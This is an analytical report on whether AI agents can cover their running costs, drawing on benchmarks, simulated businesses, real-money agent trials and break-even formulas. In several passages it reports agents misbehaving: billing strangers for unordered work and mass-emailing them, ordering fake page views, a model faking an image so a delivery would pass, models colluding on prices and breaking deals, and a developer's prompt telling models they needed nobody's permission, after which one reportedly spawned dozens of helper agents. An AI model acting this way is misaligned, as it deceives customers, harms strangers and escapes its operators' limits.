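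Suppose each model spent a third of its limit on average, or $50 for Fable 5 and $17 for Opus 4.8. At $600 per completed project, Fable 5 would make a profit of $45 per attempt and Opus 4.8 would make $33. At $231 per project, Fable 5 would lose $13 per attempt and Opus 4.8 would make about $3. Which model is the better choice therefore depends on figures that nobody has published.

The November ranking makes a clearer case for the strongest model. Fable 5.2 could cost $47 more per project to run than Astra and still earn more after costs, even if each completed project were worth only $231. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists a lower token price for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, which completed fewer than half as many projects.

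It is harder to say how a cheap model would do, because the July ranking on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* doesn't include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or any other open-weight model. Its 15 entries are all closed models or products from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The weakest, at 0.8%, is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a former frontier model. The leaders score far higher than last year's models, but last year's models were not especially cheap, and they ran with smaller budgets and poorer tools.

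### Longer projects were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the July results by how long they had taken a professional, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time increased. This also conflicts with a simple version of the argument that cheap models fail on long jobs. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game.

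Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so these results could miss a moderate decline. They also don't show that mistakes stop compounding, because human time may be a poor measure of how many steps a varied project takes an agent or how difficult those steps are. The type of work is probably a better guide than its length for an agent choosing among freelance jobs. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and data collection, and had more trouble with projects in which many files must be consistent with each other, such as a building shown from several angles.

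An agent also can't rely on another model to identify which projects went well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's deliveries, while people accepted 8.3%. Even if it accepted every good delivery, more than half of those it accepted were bad, and for GPT-5.5 the share was nearly two thirds. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it didn't match the picture.

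### Running a simulated business

A business can lose money slowly through many small decisions, whereas a freelance project ends with one delivery. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to measure how well agents handle such decisions. The agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. No one has to approve its work, and its score depends on the money it makes.

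In the original 2025 version, agents started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with less than $500. The cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku lost money on average, finishing with about $370. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or became stuck on an imagined problem and stopped running the business. The stronger models did this too, but less often. An average balance is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent would stay in business, because a real agent that went bankrupt could not start again.

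Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, many times what the best models make.

In a competitive version, three models ran neighbouring vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. In an earlier comparison, GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, even though GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who complained of a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none.

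It is unclear whether these balances include the cost of running the model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, states that the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens, and that a run produces 60 to 100 million of them. At that rate, a business that starts with $500 would owe $6,000 to $10,000, so probably one of the figures is wrong or the business does not pay the full charge. The token count may include text that the model rereads at each step. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens written and, at the cached rate used earlier, $0.20 per million reread, so 100 million tokens would cost $4,000 if all were written and $20 if all were reread from the cache. Subtracting the model's cost could therefore turn a simulated profit of a few thousand dollars into a loss or barely change it.

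### Finding customers and keeping the price

Both kinds of test give the agent a simpler market than it would face in practice. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client, working in a team, or waiting before anyone can judge the result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, accept that models that improve on such tests should also become more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean full automation. More recent evidence supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

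Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because models could already do many of those projects. An agent looking for easy income would start with this kind of work, so its success rate could be higher than the rates in the index.

In the index, a rejected project costs the agent only the computing it used. Manus failed 234 projects, so an extra cost of $5 per failure, from a dispute or a bad review, would have eliminated its $1,158 surplus.

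The index also supplies all 240 projects, so the models don't have to search or wait for work. Sonnet's surplus of $3 per project would leave very little to cover the cost of doing either. In the earlier example, checking for work every ten minutes costs $11.52 a day on Fable 5.2, so an agent with Sonnet's surplus would need to complete about four projects a day to cover the checking alone.

Competition would also lower the price. The revenue figures assume that an agent collects the full fee a person once charged. But Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the saving to a buyer who always uses the cheapest method that works:

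autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total human price)

If an agent completes a $200 project for $2.34, the first measure counts the whole $200 as the agent's income, and the second counts $197.66 as the buyer's saving, but the agent and the buyer cannot both keep the same money. If many agents competed, the buyer would probably get most of the gain, though the price would still have to cover failed attempts. Manus spent about $94 for each project it completed, and those projects paid $287 on average, so its fees could have fallen by two thirds before it lost money.

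Buyers can also do the work themselves with the same models. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the projects in the index would fall in that range. Postings for writing jobs fell by 32% in 2025, and those for translation fell by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

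Demand is growing for some other work, including generative AI and creative production, where the number of contracts rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026 but average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The findings may differ because they cover different kinds of contract. The better-paid projects may also be harder for a new agent to win, because nearly half of the AI-related computing jobs in Huxiu's figures require expert-level experience.

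## Trials in which agents spent and earned real money

In 2025 and 2026, several companies and hobbyists gave agents real money and left them to find paying customers. These trials differed from freelance benchmarks, which supply the jobs, and from simulated businesses, which supply the customers. Most of the agents earned nothing, or a few cents for each dollar they spent.

### One model for 24 hours

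Bottleneck Labs, a research group that tests agents, started with a single model. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users, a computer, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*).

The agent gained five users and no revenue. Its balance fell by $99.50, the price of a campaign it set up with a service that pays people to test apps. It ran the campaign to raise its user count and offered the testers an incentive to buy the app. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The remaining $347.50 is presumably the computing bill, which would come to about $14.50 an hour.

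The set-up caused some of the failure. The agent couldn't use its payment cards, partly because the bank's card service was broken. It couldn't log in to two advertising platforms, and bot checks kept it from posting on several websites. The computer also ran out of memory and froze for three hours. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. Its best result came when the founder of a patient support group agreed to its polite request to post about the app on the group's forum.

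### Seven models for 72 hours

A larger trial followed in August. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven frontier models each received a computer, a bank account with $300, a payment account and an email address. Each model had 72 hours and was told to make as much money as possible, starting at once.

The agents made 27,053 tool calls and earned no genuine revenue. The only payment was $5 that Grok 4.5 sent to itself. Together they spent $359.80 from their bank accounts. The computing bill, which didn't come out of those accounts, was $2,833.35, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). Seven agents ran for 72 hours each, so computing cost about $405 per agent, or $5.60 an hour. An agent that had to pay this from its own $300 would have run out of money after 53 hours.

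That average understates the cost of an hour of work, because Bottleneck Labs stopped two runs early and almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. If the agents were active for 40% of the 504 hours, each active hour cost about $14, close to the figure for the 24-hour run.

The published totals combine all seven models, but four of them show how differently the agents used their time.

| Model | What it offered | What happened |
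|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | Paid audits of public code | Sent free samples, then invoices for work nobody had ordered |
| Grok 4.5 | Rewritten CVs | Emailed several hundred job seekers, some of them repeatedly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repairs to companies' web pages | Spent $58 on advertising and got one $19 order, without payment |
| Muse 1.2 | A CV service | Ordered 6,000 fake page views, then slept for over 40 hours |

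According to etailment, GPT-5.6 Sol's advertising brought 48 visitors. Bottleneck Labs counts only 11 authentic visitors for the whole trial, so most of the 48 may have been bots.

Qwen came closest to selling something useful. A developer wrote publicly that he found its free audit helpful, but he had agreed to post about the service in return for the audit, so this is weak evidence of quality. His post brought no paying customers.

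### Costs to people outside the trial

The seven agents sent 2,797 emails, most of them unwanted. If each email took ten seconds to read and delete, together they took up nearly eight hours of the recipients' time. Qwen and Grok also billed strangers a total of $12,431. When Bottleneck Labs learned of the complaints, it stopped both runs, cancelled every invoice and disabled the accounts.

None of this harm appears in the agents' accounts. If a few strangers had paid by mistake, the trial would have recorded their payments as revenue, although they had bought nothing. A test of whether an agent covers its costs therefore has to check where the money came from.

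According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs attributes the behaviour to real misalignment in the models, meaning that they pursued the goal in ways that broke legal or social limits. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI training, instead blames the instruction, which rewarded revenue and set no limits. The instruction probably contributed, but most people would not need a rule against billing strangers. The behaviour is also bad for business, because email services blocked the agents and an agent without working accounts cannot sell anything. Bottleneck Labs now plans to run its experiments only in simulation, so it is unlikely to repeat the trial with newer models.

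### Agents looking for small jobs

One agent, Pip, did find customers after a burst of publicity. It runs on iLands, a platform launched in July 2026 whose agents have limited credit. Like Automaton, Pip stops when its money runs out, although iLands keeps its memory and people can top up its account. On 9 September, Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, to ask for small paid jobs such as portraits or web research. It claimed to have enough credit for about two and a half months.

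Shevlin posted the email on X. The Greek site Newmoney, citing iLands, reports that one reader then gave Pip a $20 job and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. The Czech site Smartmania reports that Shevlin himself paid the $50. Neither report gives Pip's running costs, so it is unclear whether the $70 covered them.

Other agents can't count on the same luck, because iLands has about 80,000 active agents and the novelty that won Pip its customers is already fading. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received more than 50 emails from such agents in one week, according to Newmoney. Most asked for money, and he answered none of them. Agents on iLands can hire each other, but that only moves money between them.

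The evidence for Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, is weaker. A developer who calls himself Vechen told several frontier models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. He claims that Gemini 4 Neon then created about 40 helper agents, entered online contests for AI systems and won about $5 in 30 hours. OhmyNews reports the claim but does not verify it. If the claim is true, the prizes came to about 17 cents an hour. Even without helpers, an agent that cost $1 an hour to run, MiniMax's figure for M2.5, would have lost about $25 over the same period.

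*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* is a blog post by samiopenlife, which presents itself as an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. It reports a single sale, a bot built for a client in the second week. According to the post, two publishing platforms later closed the agent's accounts, one job market for agents rejected all its bids, and another brought no work. The $50 would have covered spending of 63 cents a day over the 79 days. The post is self-published and asks readers for money, so its author has a reason to make the situation sound desperate.

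Even with 11 agents and one person who set its direction, a software company lost money. The newsletter *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* reports that the company spent $4,999 and earned $207. The agents built seven products, but the company concluded that its bottleneck was getting them to buyers. It claims that its ratio of spending to revenue fell from 121 to 19, but its totals give a ratio of 24.

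In *I Ran a Company with 11 AI Agents for 30 Days*, Mark combined expensive and cheap models, which can lower costs. Claude Opus 4.6 managed the company, cheaper Claude models worked under it, and four programming agents ran on local Qwen models. The agents finished 896 tasks and built eight products, but they earned nothing because nobody bought their work.

The table compares the cases that report both spending and revenue.

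| Case | Length | Spent | Earned | Earned per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an iPhone app | 24 hours | $447 | $0 | 0 cents |
| Seven frontier models | 72 hours | $3,193 | $0 | 0 cents |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 | 2 cents |
| Software company with 11 agents | 30 days | $4,999 | $207 | 4 cents |

The only information on the last two rows is what the operators chose to publish. People whose agents make money may prefer to keep quiet about it, so these cases can't show how common success is.

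### Shops with ready customers

Agents have done better where customers were already nearby. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Anthropic chose the shop as a simple first test of whether AI could manage and acquire economic resources. The agent lost money. Employees persuaded it to give discounts and sell metal cubes far below cost.

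Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave the agent a browser for comparing suppliers, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic changed the model and the tools at the same time, so the results don't show how much the better model contributed. One of the most effective changes was a rule that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. That rule would cost little to add to an agent on a cheap model.

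Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The new agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. The same problem arises when one copy of a model checks another's work.

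Project Vend was still far from a self-supporting business. Its customers were Anthropic's employees, and people stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and approved purchases. Anthropic does not mention charging the business for this labor or for running Claude. The profits also depended on customers behaving reasonably. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom with $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and the business failed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

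Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent based on Claude $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees and a rent of $7,500 a month. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The rent alone is about $250 a day. Computing would add $135 a day at the average rate in the Bottleneck Labs trial, so the shop would still have most of its costs even if the model were free.

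An AI-run café in Stockholm had a busier start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). High sales don't prove that the café made a profit, and press coverage may have attracted some of the customers. Still, a café can sell to people who walk past, which an agent with a new email address cannot do.

### With no customers, the cheapest model loses least

If nobody is willing to pay, the revenue term pV in the profit formula pV − c is zero whatever the model can do. The agent loses c on each attempt, so a more expensive model loses money faster. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, an agent used almost no computing while it slept, so sleeping was its cheapest option as long as nobody was buying.

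On the 50-step job priced earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 1/61 as much as Claude Fable 5.2. At that ratio, computing for all seven agents would have cost $46 instead of $2,833, and one sale of Qwen's cheapest audit, at $49, would have covered it. The agents would still have spent $360 on other purchases, so an agent running on a cheap model also has to choose its purchases carefully.

A stronger model could justify its cost by finding more customers. Over 72 hours, the seven agents spent an average of $405 each on computing and made no sales. A model that cost 1/61 as much to run would have reduced that to less than $7. At $49 a sale, the stronger model would need at least nine more sales than the cheaper one in those three days to make up the difference.

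The trial doesn't show whether a stronger model would attract more customers than a cheaper one. Each model had only one run, two runs ended early, and Bottleneck Labs chose seven frontier models, none of them picked for low cost. Stronger models usually earn more in simulated businesses, but there the demand is part of the simulation.

### Would more time or a better model have helped?

Build Fast with AI rightly accepts that 72 hours is short and that writing to strangers is a very hard way to make a first sale. The only sale by samiopenlife came in its second week, so a three-day trial would have missed it. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial had new accounts and no reputation, and the three-day deadline gave them little reason to build one.

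The models have also improved since the runs, which took place around 10 August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has since taken a clear lead on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that can finish more kinds of work can offer more services, and it might also choose better products or write more convincing advertisements.

Bad luck alone does not explain the losses, though. If sales are rare and independent, a trial with no sales is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of up to three sales per trial. Three of Qwen's cheapest audits would have brought in $147, and three sales at its highest price of $599 would have brought in $1,797. Both are well below the $3,193 that the agents spent. To break even, they would have needed a better way to find customers or much lower costs.

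With more time, an agent could build a reputation and win repeat business, but the longer cases were not very encouraging. Some of the obstacles in them have little to do with the model's capability. A stronger model may write a better bid, but it still has to deal with closed accounts, bot checks and customers who ignore email from software.

Waiting also costs money. At $5.60 an hour, two weeks without a sale cost about $1,900. An agent that only checks for work every ten minutes, as in the earlier example, would cost about $160 to run for two weeks with Fable 5.2 and $3 with V4.1 Flash.

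The stronger model may therefore be worth paying for only when there is a job to do. Pip spent 75 days looking for work and found two jobs worth $70 in total. An agent with the same record would make about $49 before other costs if it used V4.1 Flash to look for work and Fable 5.2 to do the jobs, at $2.43 per job. If it used Fable 5.2 for everything, it would lose about $800.

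## Is there a break-even capability level below the frontier?

An agent can use a cheap model to look for work, but it still needs a model that can do the work at a profit. The break-even capability level is the capability of the least capable model whose expected profit is zero or more on at least one available job. If capability is measured by half-life, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the break-even level is the shortest half-life that meets this condition.

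The break-even capability level depends on which jobs exist, what they pay and who is allowed to do them, so the same model can earn more than it costs to run in one trade and less in another.

### Why a weak model can always take a shorter job

Suppose customers pay w for each human-hour of work, an attempt costs the agent k per human-hour, and the failure rate is constant. On a task of length t, the expected profit is

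w·t·2^(−t/h) − k·t

If the pay w exceeds the running cost k, there is no minimum capability level for making a profit. A model with half-life h has a positive expected profit on any task shorter than h·log₂(w/k), and that length is above zero however short the half-life is. For example, a model with a half-life of ten seconds could still make money on work that takes a person a few seconds.

A model with a shorter half-life would earn just as much for the same amount of work. If work pays $30 per human-hour and the model costs $1 per human-hour to run, the most profitable task is always about 1.32 half-lives long. A model with a one-hour half-life makes $14.54 on a 79-minute task, and a model with a one-minute half-life makes 24 cents on a 79-second task. Both make about $11 per human-hour of work attempted.

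### What creates a minimum

Most kinds of work are not sold in 79-second pieces. If the shortest available job takes t hours, the model needs a half-life of at least t / log₂(w/k). For two-hour jobs at the same pay and running cost, that is 2 / log₂(30), or about 24 minutes. A model at this level succeeds once in 30 attempts on average, and the $60 fee just covers 30 attempts at $2 each.

Costs that do not shrink with the size of the job also set a minimum capability level. If finding a job and collecting the payment costs $1, the weakest viable model must make an average of $1 on its best job before that cost. Such a model has a half-life of about four minutes, and its best job takes a person five and a half minutes and pays $2.73. At $5 per job, the minimum half-life rises to 21 minutes. A daily cost, such as a server, also sets a minimum when jobs are limited, but it hardly matters if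 the agent can spread it over unlimited jobs.

A failure charge sets a minimum capability level only if it doesn't shrink with the job. If the charge always equals the fee, the agent needs to succeed about 52% of the time to break even, whatever the job's length, and a weak model can do that on short enough jobs. A fixed charge F, such as the damage from a bad review, does set a minimum. On very short jobs, a model with a constant failure rate and a half-life of h hours makes about 0.69/h job-ruining mistakes per human-hour of work, and shortening the jobs further doesn't reduce that number. It therefore needs a half-life above 0.69·F / (w − k) to make a profit, which is 29 minutes for a $20 charge.

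For a job of a given length, one formula covers all these costs:

h_min = t / log₂[(V + F) / (c + F + g)]

V is the fee, c is the cost per attempt and g is any other cost per job. The table applies the formula to the two-hour job, with g set to zero. The last column uses the earlier Weibull curve, on which success falls more slowly as jobs get longer.

| Charge for each failure | Success rate needed | Half-life needed, constant rate | Half-life needed, Weibull |
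|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |
| $20 | 28% | 64 minutes | 43 minutes |
| $60, the same as the fee | 52% | 2.1 hours | 2.2 hours |
| $540, nine times the fee | 90% | 13.6 hours | 49 hours |

The 24-minute figure assumes that customers will reject 29 out of 30 deliveries without complaint, or that the agent can identify the good one at no cost. A charge for each failed delivery raises the required half-life fivefold if it equals the fee, and more than thirtyfold if it is nine times the fee.

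### Which models are above the level

METR estimates that the best models' 50% horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about six hours in December 2025 and at least 16 hours by May 2026. Frontier models had therefore passed the first three constant-rate levels in the table by the end of 2025 and the last by May 2026.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January on its general index of capability. The best closed models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points corresponds to about seven months of progress. The two estimates of the lag differ partly because scores rise in jumps. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. A closed model had passed that score five months earlier, but the best closed model in April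 was nearly eight points ahead.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's index. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, because open models do worse on tests with private questions. It also warns that some outside sellers may run open models badly, which would inflate the gap on private tests. An agent that buys from such a seller would also get the worse version.

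If the best closed model has a 16-hour half-life and half-lives double every 89 days, the best open-weight model would have a half-life of about 6.2 hours with a four-month lag, 3.0 hours with a seven-month lag and 2.4 hours with an eight-month lag. All three are above the break-even level of 2.1 hours for a failure charge equal to the fee, but none is near the level for a charge of nine times the fee. These estimates are rough because they apply a lag measured on one kind of test to another. Paid work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and if that halved the half-lives, only the four-month estimate would still be above 2.1 hours.

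Models that fit on one graphics card are much closer to breaking even. If 50 steps correspond to one human-hour, the per-step reliabilities Siraj and Barbati measured on account changes imply a half-life of about 70 minutes for Qwen3.8 27B and 16 minutes for Qwen3 8B. If failures cost nothing, the larger model could break even on two-hour jobs of this kind, but the smaller one could not. But on order totals, the smaller model's half-life would be nearly seven hours.

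### The case that cheap models are enough

The argument for cheap models has three premises: much paid work is short or divides into short pieces, someone can check it cheaply, and cheap models do it reliably enough. Belcak and colleagues argue similarly about an agent's individual calls to a model.

The premise about reliability has gained support. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. Both models are open-weight, but Kimi K3 was mid-priced in the test of commissioned work, so this supports the case for models below the frontier more than the case for small ones.

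Cheap models also have a very large cost advantage on some work. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, found that a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, more than 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with a GLM model. The GLM figure is an upper bound, because the researchers had no record of any cache discount. Even if Astra succeeded 20 percentage points more often, it would be more profitable only on tasks that paid over $42.

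The premise about short work is harder to defend, because customers can use an AI model themselves for short, easily checked tasks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults, conducted with Ipsos, in which one in five US workers said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. The figure includes coworkers, so it does not measure lost freelance income, but it suggests that customers have the least reason to pay for the jobs a weak agent could do best.

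If no program can check the work, as with most designs and reports, a cheap model needs the longer half-lives in the lower rows of the table to break even.

### The case that only frontier models are enough

The argument against a break-even level below the frontier is that customers punish bad work, short jobs pay too little to cover the cost of finding them, and only frontier models are reliable enough for longer jobs.

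Some customers charge heavy penalties for failure, and a penalty of nine times the fee would rule out every model with a half-life under 13.6 hours. But that threshold stays fixed while models improve. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, a model line would go from a half-life of 24 minutes to 13.6 hours in about 15 months. The claim may therefore be true of a particular kind of job at one date and false a year later at the same pay.

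The premise about small jobs is weaker than it looks, because a $1 cost per job requires a half-life of only about four minutes. The premise is much stronger if finding each customer costs tens of dollars.

Frontier models are also not always much more reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and that as few as three percentage points separate the top 15. On a $60 job with a $60 failure charge, three points are worth $3.60 per attempt, which would not cover the $8.41 difference between Astra and GLM on the data tasks. The frontier's lead is much larger on freelance projects, where Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many as any other company's model.

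Stanford HAI also reports that agents still fail about one attempt in three on structured tests. A two-in-three success rate is enough when a failure costs as much as the fee, but far too low when a failure costs nine times the fee. Even the leading models are not good enough for sufficiently demanding work, such as Epoch AI's staff tasks.

### The case that customers are the constraint

A third view is that current models can already do some work for less than it pays, but agents lack buyers and permission to trade, which a better model would not fix. The main evidence is the real-money trials, in which most agents found no customers.

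The break-even formula can include the cost of finding customers. If each approach to a possible customer costs s and a share a of those approached place an order, finding one job costs s/a, which counts towards g. On the two-hour job, even a perfect model breaks even only if s/a is at most $58. If each approach costs one cent and one person in a thousand places an order, finding customers adds $10 per job and the required half-life rises from 24 to 52 minutes. If only one in ten thousand places an order, it adds $100 per job and no model breaks even.

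The agents in the seven-model trial did far worse than that. They spent about $1 on computing for every email they sent, so a perfect model would have needed an order from roughly one recipient in 57 to break even. They got no paid orders from 2,797 emails. The $1 figure overstates the cost of an email because it includes computing for their other activities, but the gap between the orders they needed and the orders they got is still very large.

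Permission to operate is a separate obstacle. Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of model access and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can pay them without a bank account. Being able to pay does not bring the agent customers or keep its accounts open.

The weakest premise is that capability has nothing to do with finding customers. Anthropic's office shop had customers all along, but it stopped losing money in most weeks only after it got a better model and better tools. A stronger agent might also choose services that people want, or keep more of the customers it finds. Qu and colleagues still count reliability over long tasks as a central technical bottleneck. The trials support the narrower claim that a better model adds little income while there are no customers.

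### How much falling prices help

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely. Epoch AI estimates a 13-fold fall per year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

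Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues also focus on the models with the best performance for their price. Zhu estimates how list prices vary with capability across the whole market, including many models that are poor value. An agent can switch to the cheapest model that does the job, so the approach of Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues fits its situation better. But even the cheapest models at each level of quality in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies found.

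The price that matters for the agent is the price per finished task, which is harder to estimate. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had fallen, but the November revision withdraws that claim because the data are consistent with either a fall or a rise. The revised paper also says that its data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI used to track the lowest cost.

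The dispute over how fast running costs fall affects the break-even level less than it affects the costs themselves. After a year, a running cost of $1 per human-hour would be about 60 cents at Zhu's rate and 8 cents at Epoch AI's. The half-life needed to break even on the two-hour job would fall from 24 minutes to 21 or 14. With a failure charge equal to the fee, it would fall from 126 minutes to 124 or 120. Even with free computing, the agent would then need a half-life of 120 minutes, because it must succeed half the time to cover its failures.

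Weak models may not get the largest price cuts. Gundlach and colleagues found that on graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest scores fell by a factor of only 1.7. Part of any decline comes from competition between sellers, and *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that competition stops lowering prices once they approach the cost of serving the model. Open-weight models are probably closest to that point, since anyone with the hardware can sell access to them. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models has risen by a factor of three to 18 a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

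A seller can also use cheaper computing to make a weak model more reliable. He et al. describe how a small model that reasons at length can replace a larger one that answers quickly. Extra reasoning that triples the running cost of the two-hour job, to $3 per human-hour, helps a model near the break-even level only if it lengthens the model's half-life by at least 48%. If there is a failure charge equal to the fee, a 10% longer half-life is enough.

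### Renting a machine for a small model

An agent that rents hardware pays for idle time, so its cost per job depends on how many jobs it gets. Suppose a machine for a small model rents for $1 an hour, or $24 a day. This price is invented, though Qu and colleagues cite a similar hourly running cost for MiniMax M2.5. The table shows the half-life needed for the same two-hour jobs at $60 each, assuming the machine can handle 100 a day.

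| Attempts per day | Rent per attempt | Half-life needed, no failure charge | Half-life needed, $60 failure charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | 91 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 10 | $2.40 | 26 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 100 | $0.24 | 15 minutes | 2.0 hours |

A small model on a rented machine therefore has to be much more capable to break even when work is scarce. With one job a day, it needs a half-life of an hour and a half even if failures cost nothing, which is longer than the rough estimate for Qwen3.8 27B on account changes. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, paid for by the token, would cost about eight cents per attempt and nothing while idle. The rented machine would have to handle 300 jobs a day to match that cost per attempt.

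Renting by the minute would reduce the idle time but require loading the model again for each job. Using a computer that is already running for another purpose would reduce it further, but then its owner would be paying part of the agent's costs.

### What happens when pay falls too

All these figures assume that pay stays at $30 per human-hour, but it is likely to fall if many agents can do the same work. Epoch AI reports that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that planned data centres could support more agents than the US has workers. Demand for AI is also growing quickly. He et al. report that weekly token use on OpenRouter rose nearly 68-fold in the 15 months to March 2026. But tokens are an input to agents' work, so growth in their use does not show that customers are buying more of the finished work.

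In the simplest case, the break-even level depends only on the ratio of pay to running costs, so it would stay the same if both fell at the same rate. The agent would earn less on each job but could use the same model. If other costs did not fall, the break-even level would rise. With $1 of fees per job, the two-hour job needs a model with a half-life of 28 minutes at today's assumed pay and running cost. If both fell tenfold, it would need 52 minutes. If both fell a hundredfold, the job would pay 60 cents, less than the fees, and no model could do it profitably.

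Competition can also push the price down to the best rival's cost. Suppose Fable 5.2 has a half-life of 16 hours and costs $2.43 per human-hour, which is the cost of the 50-step job if it takes a person an hour. Each successful two-hour job then costs $5.30 on average, and competing sellers might charge little more. An agent using V4.1 Flash costs eight cents per attempt, so at a price of $5.30 it still breaks even with a half-life of only 20 minutes, if checking is free.

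Checking each delivery costs the customer $3 if it takes six minutes at $30 an hour. A good result from Fable then costs $8.57 in computing and checking, while each attempt with Flash costs $3.08. To match Fable's cost per good result, Flash must succeed 36% of the time, which requires a half-life of 81 minutes.

If both models' running costs fall tenfold but checking still costs $3, Flash's savings on computing hardly matter to the customer. Flash must then succeed 79% of the time to compete, and the half-life it needs rises to nearly six hours. Cheaper computing can therefore raise the break-even level on work that a person has to check. Where a program does the checking for almost nothing, the required half-life stays at about 20 minutes.
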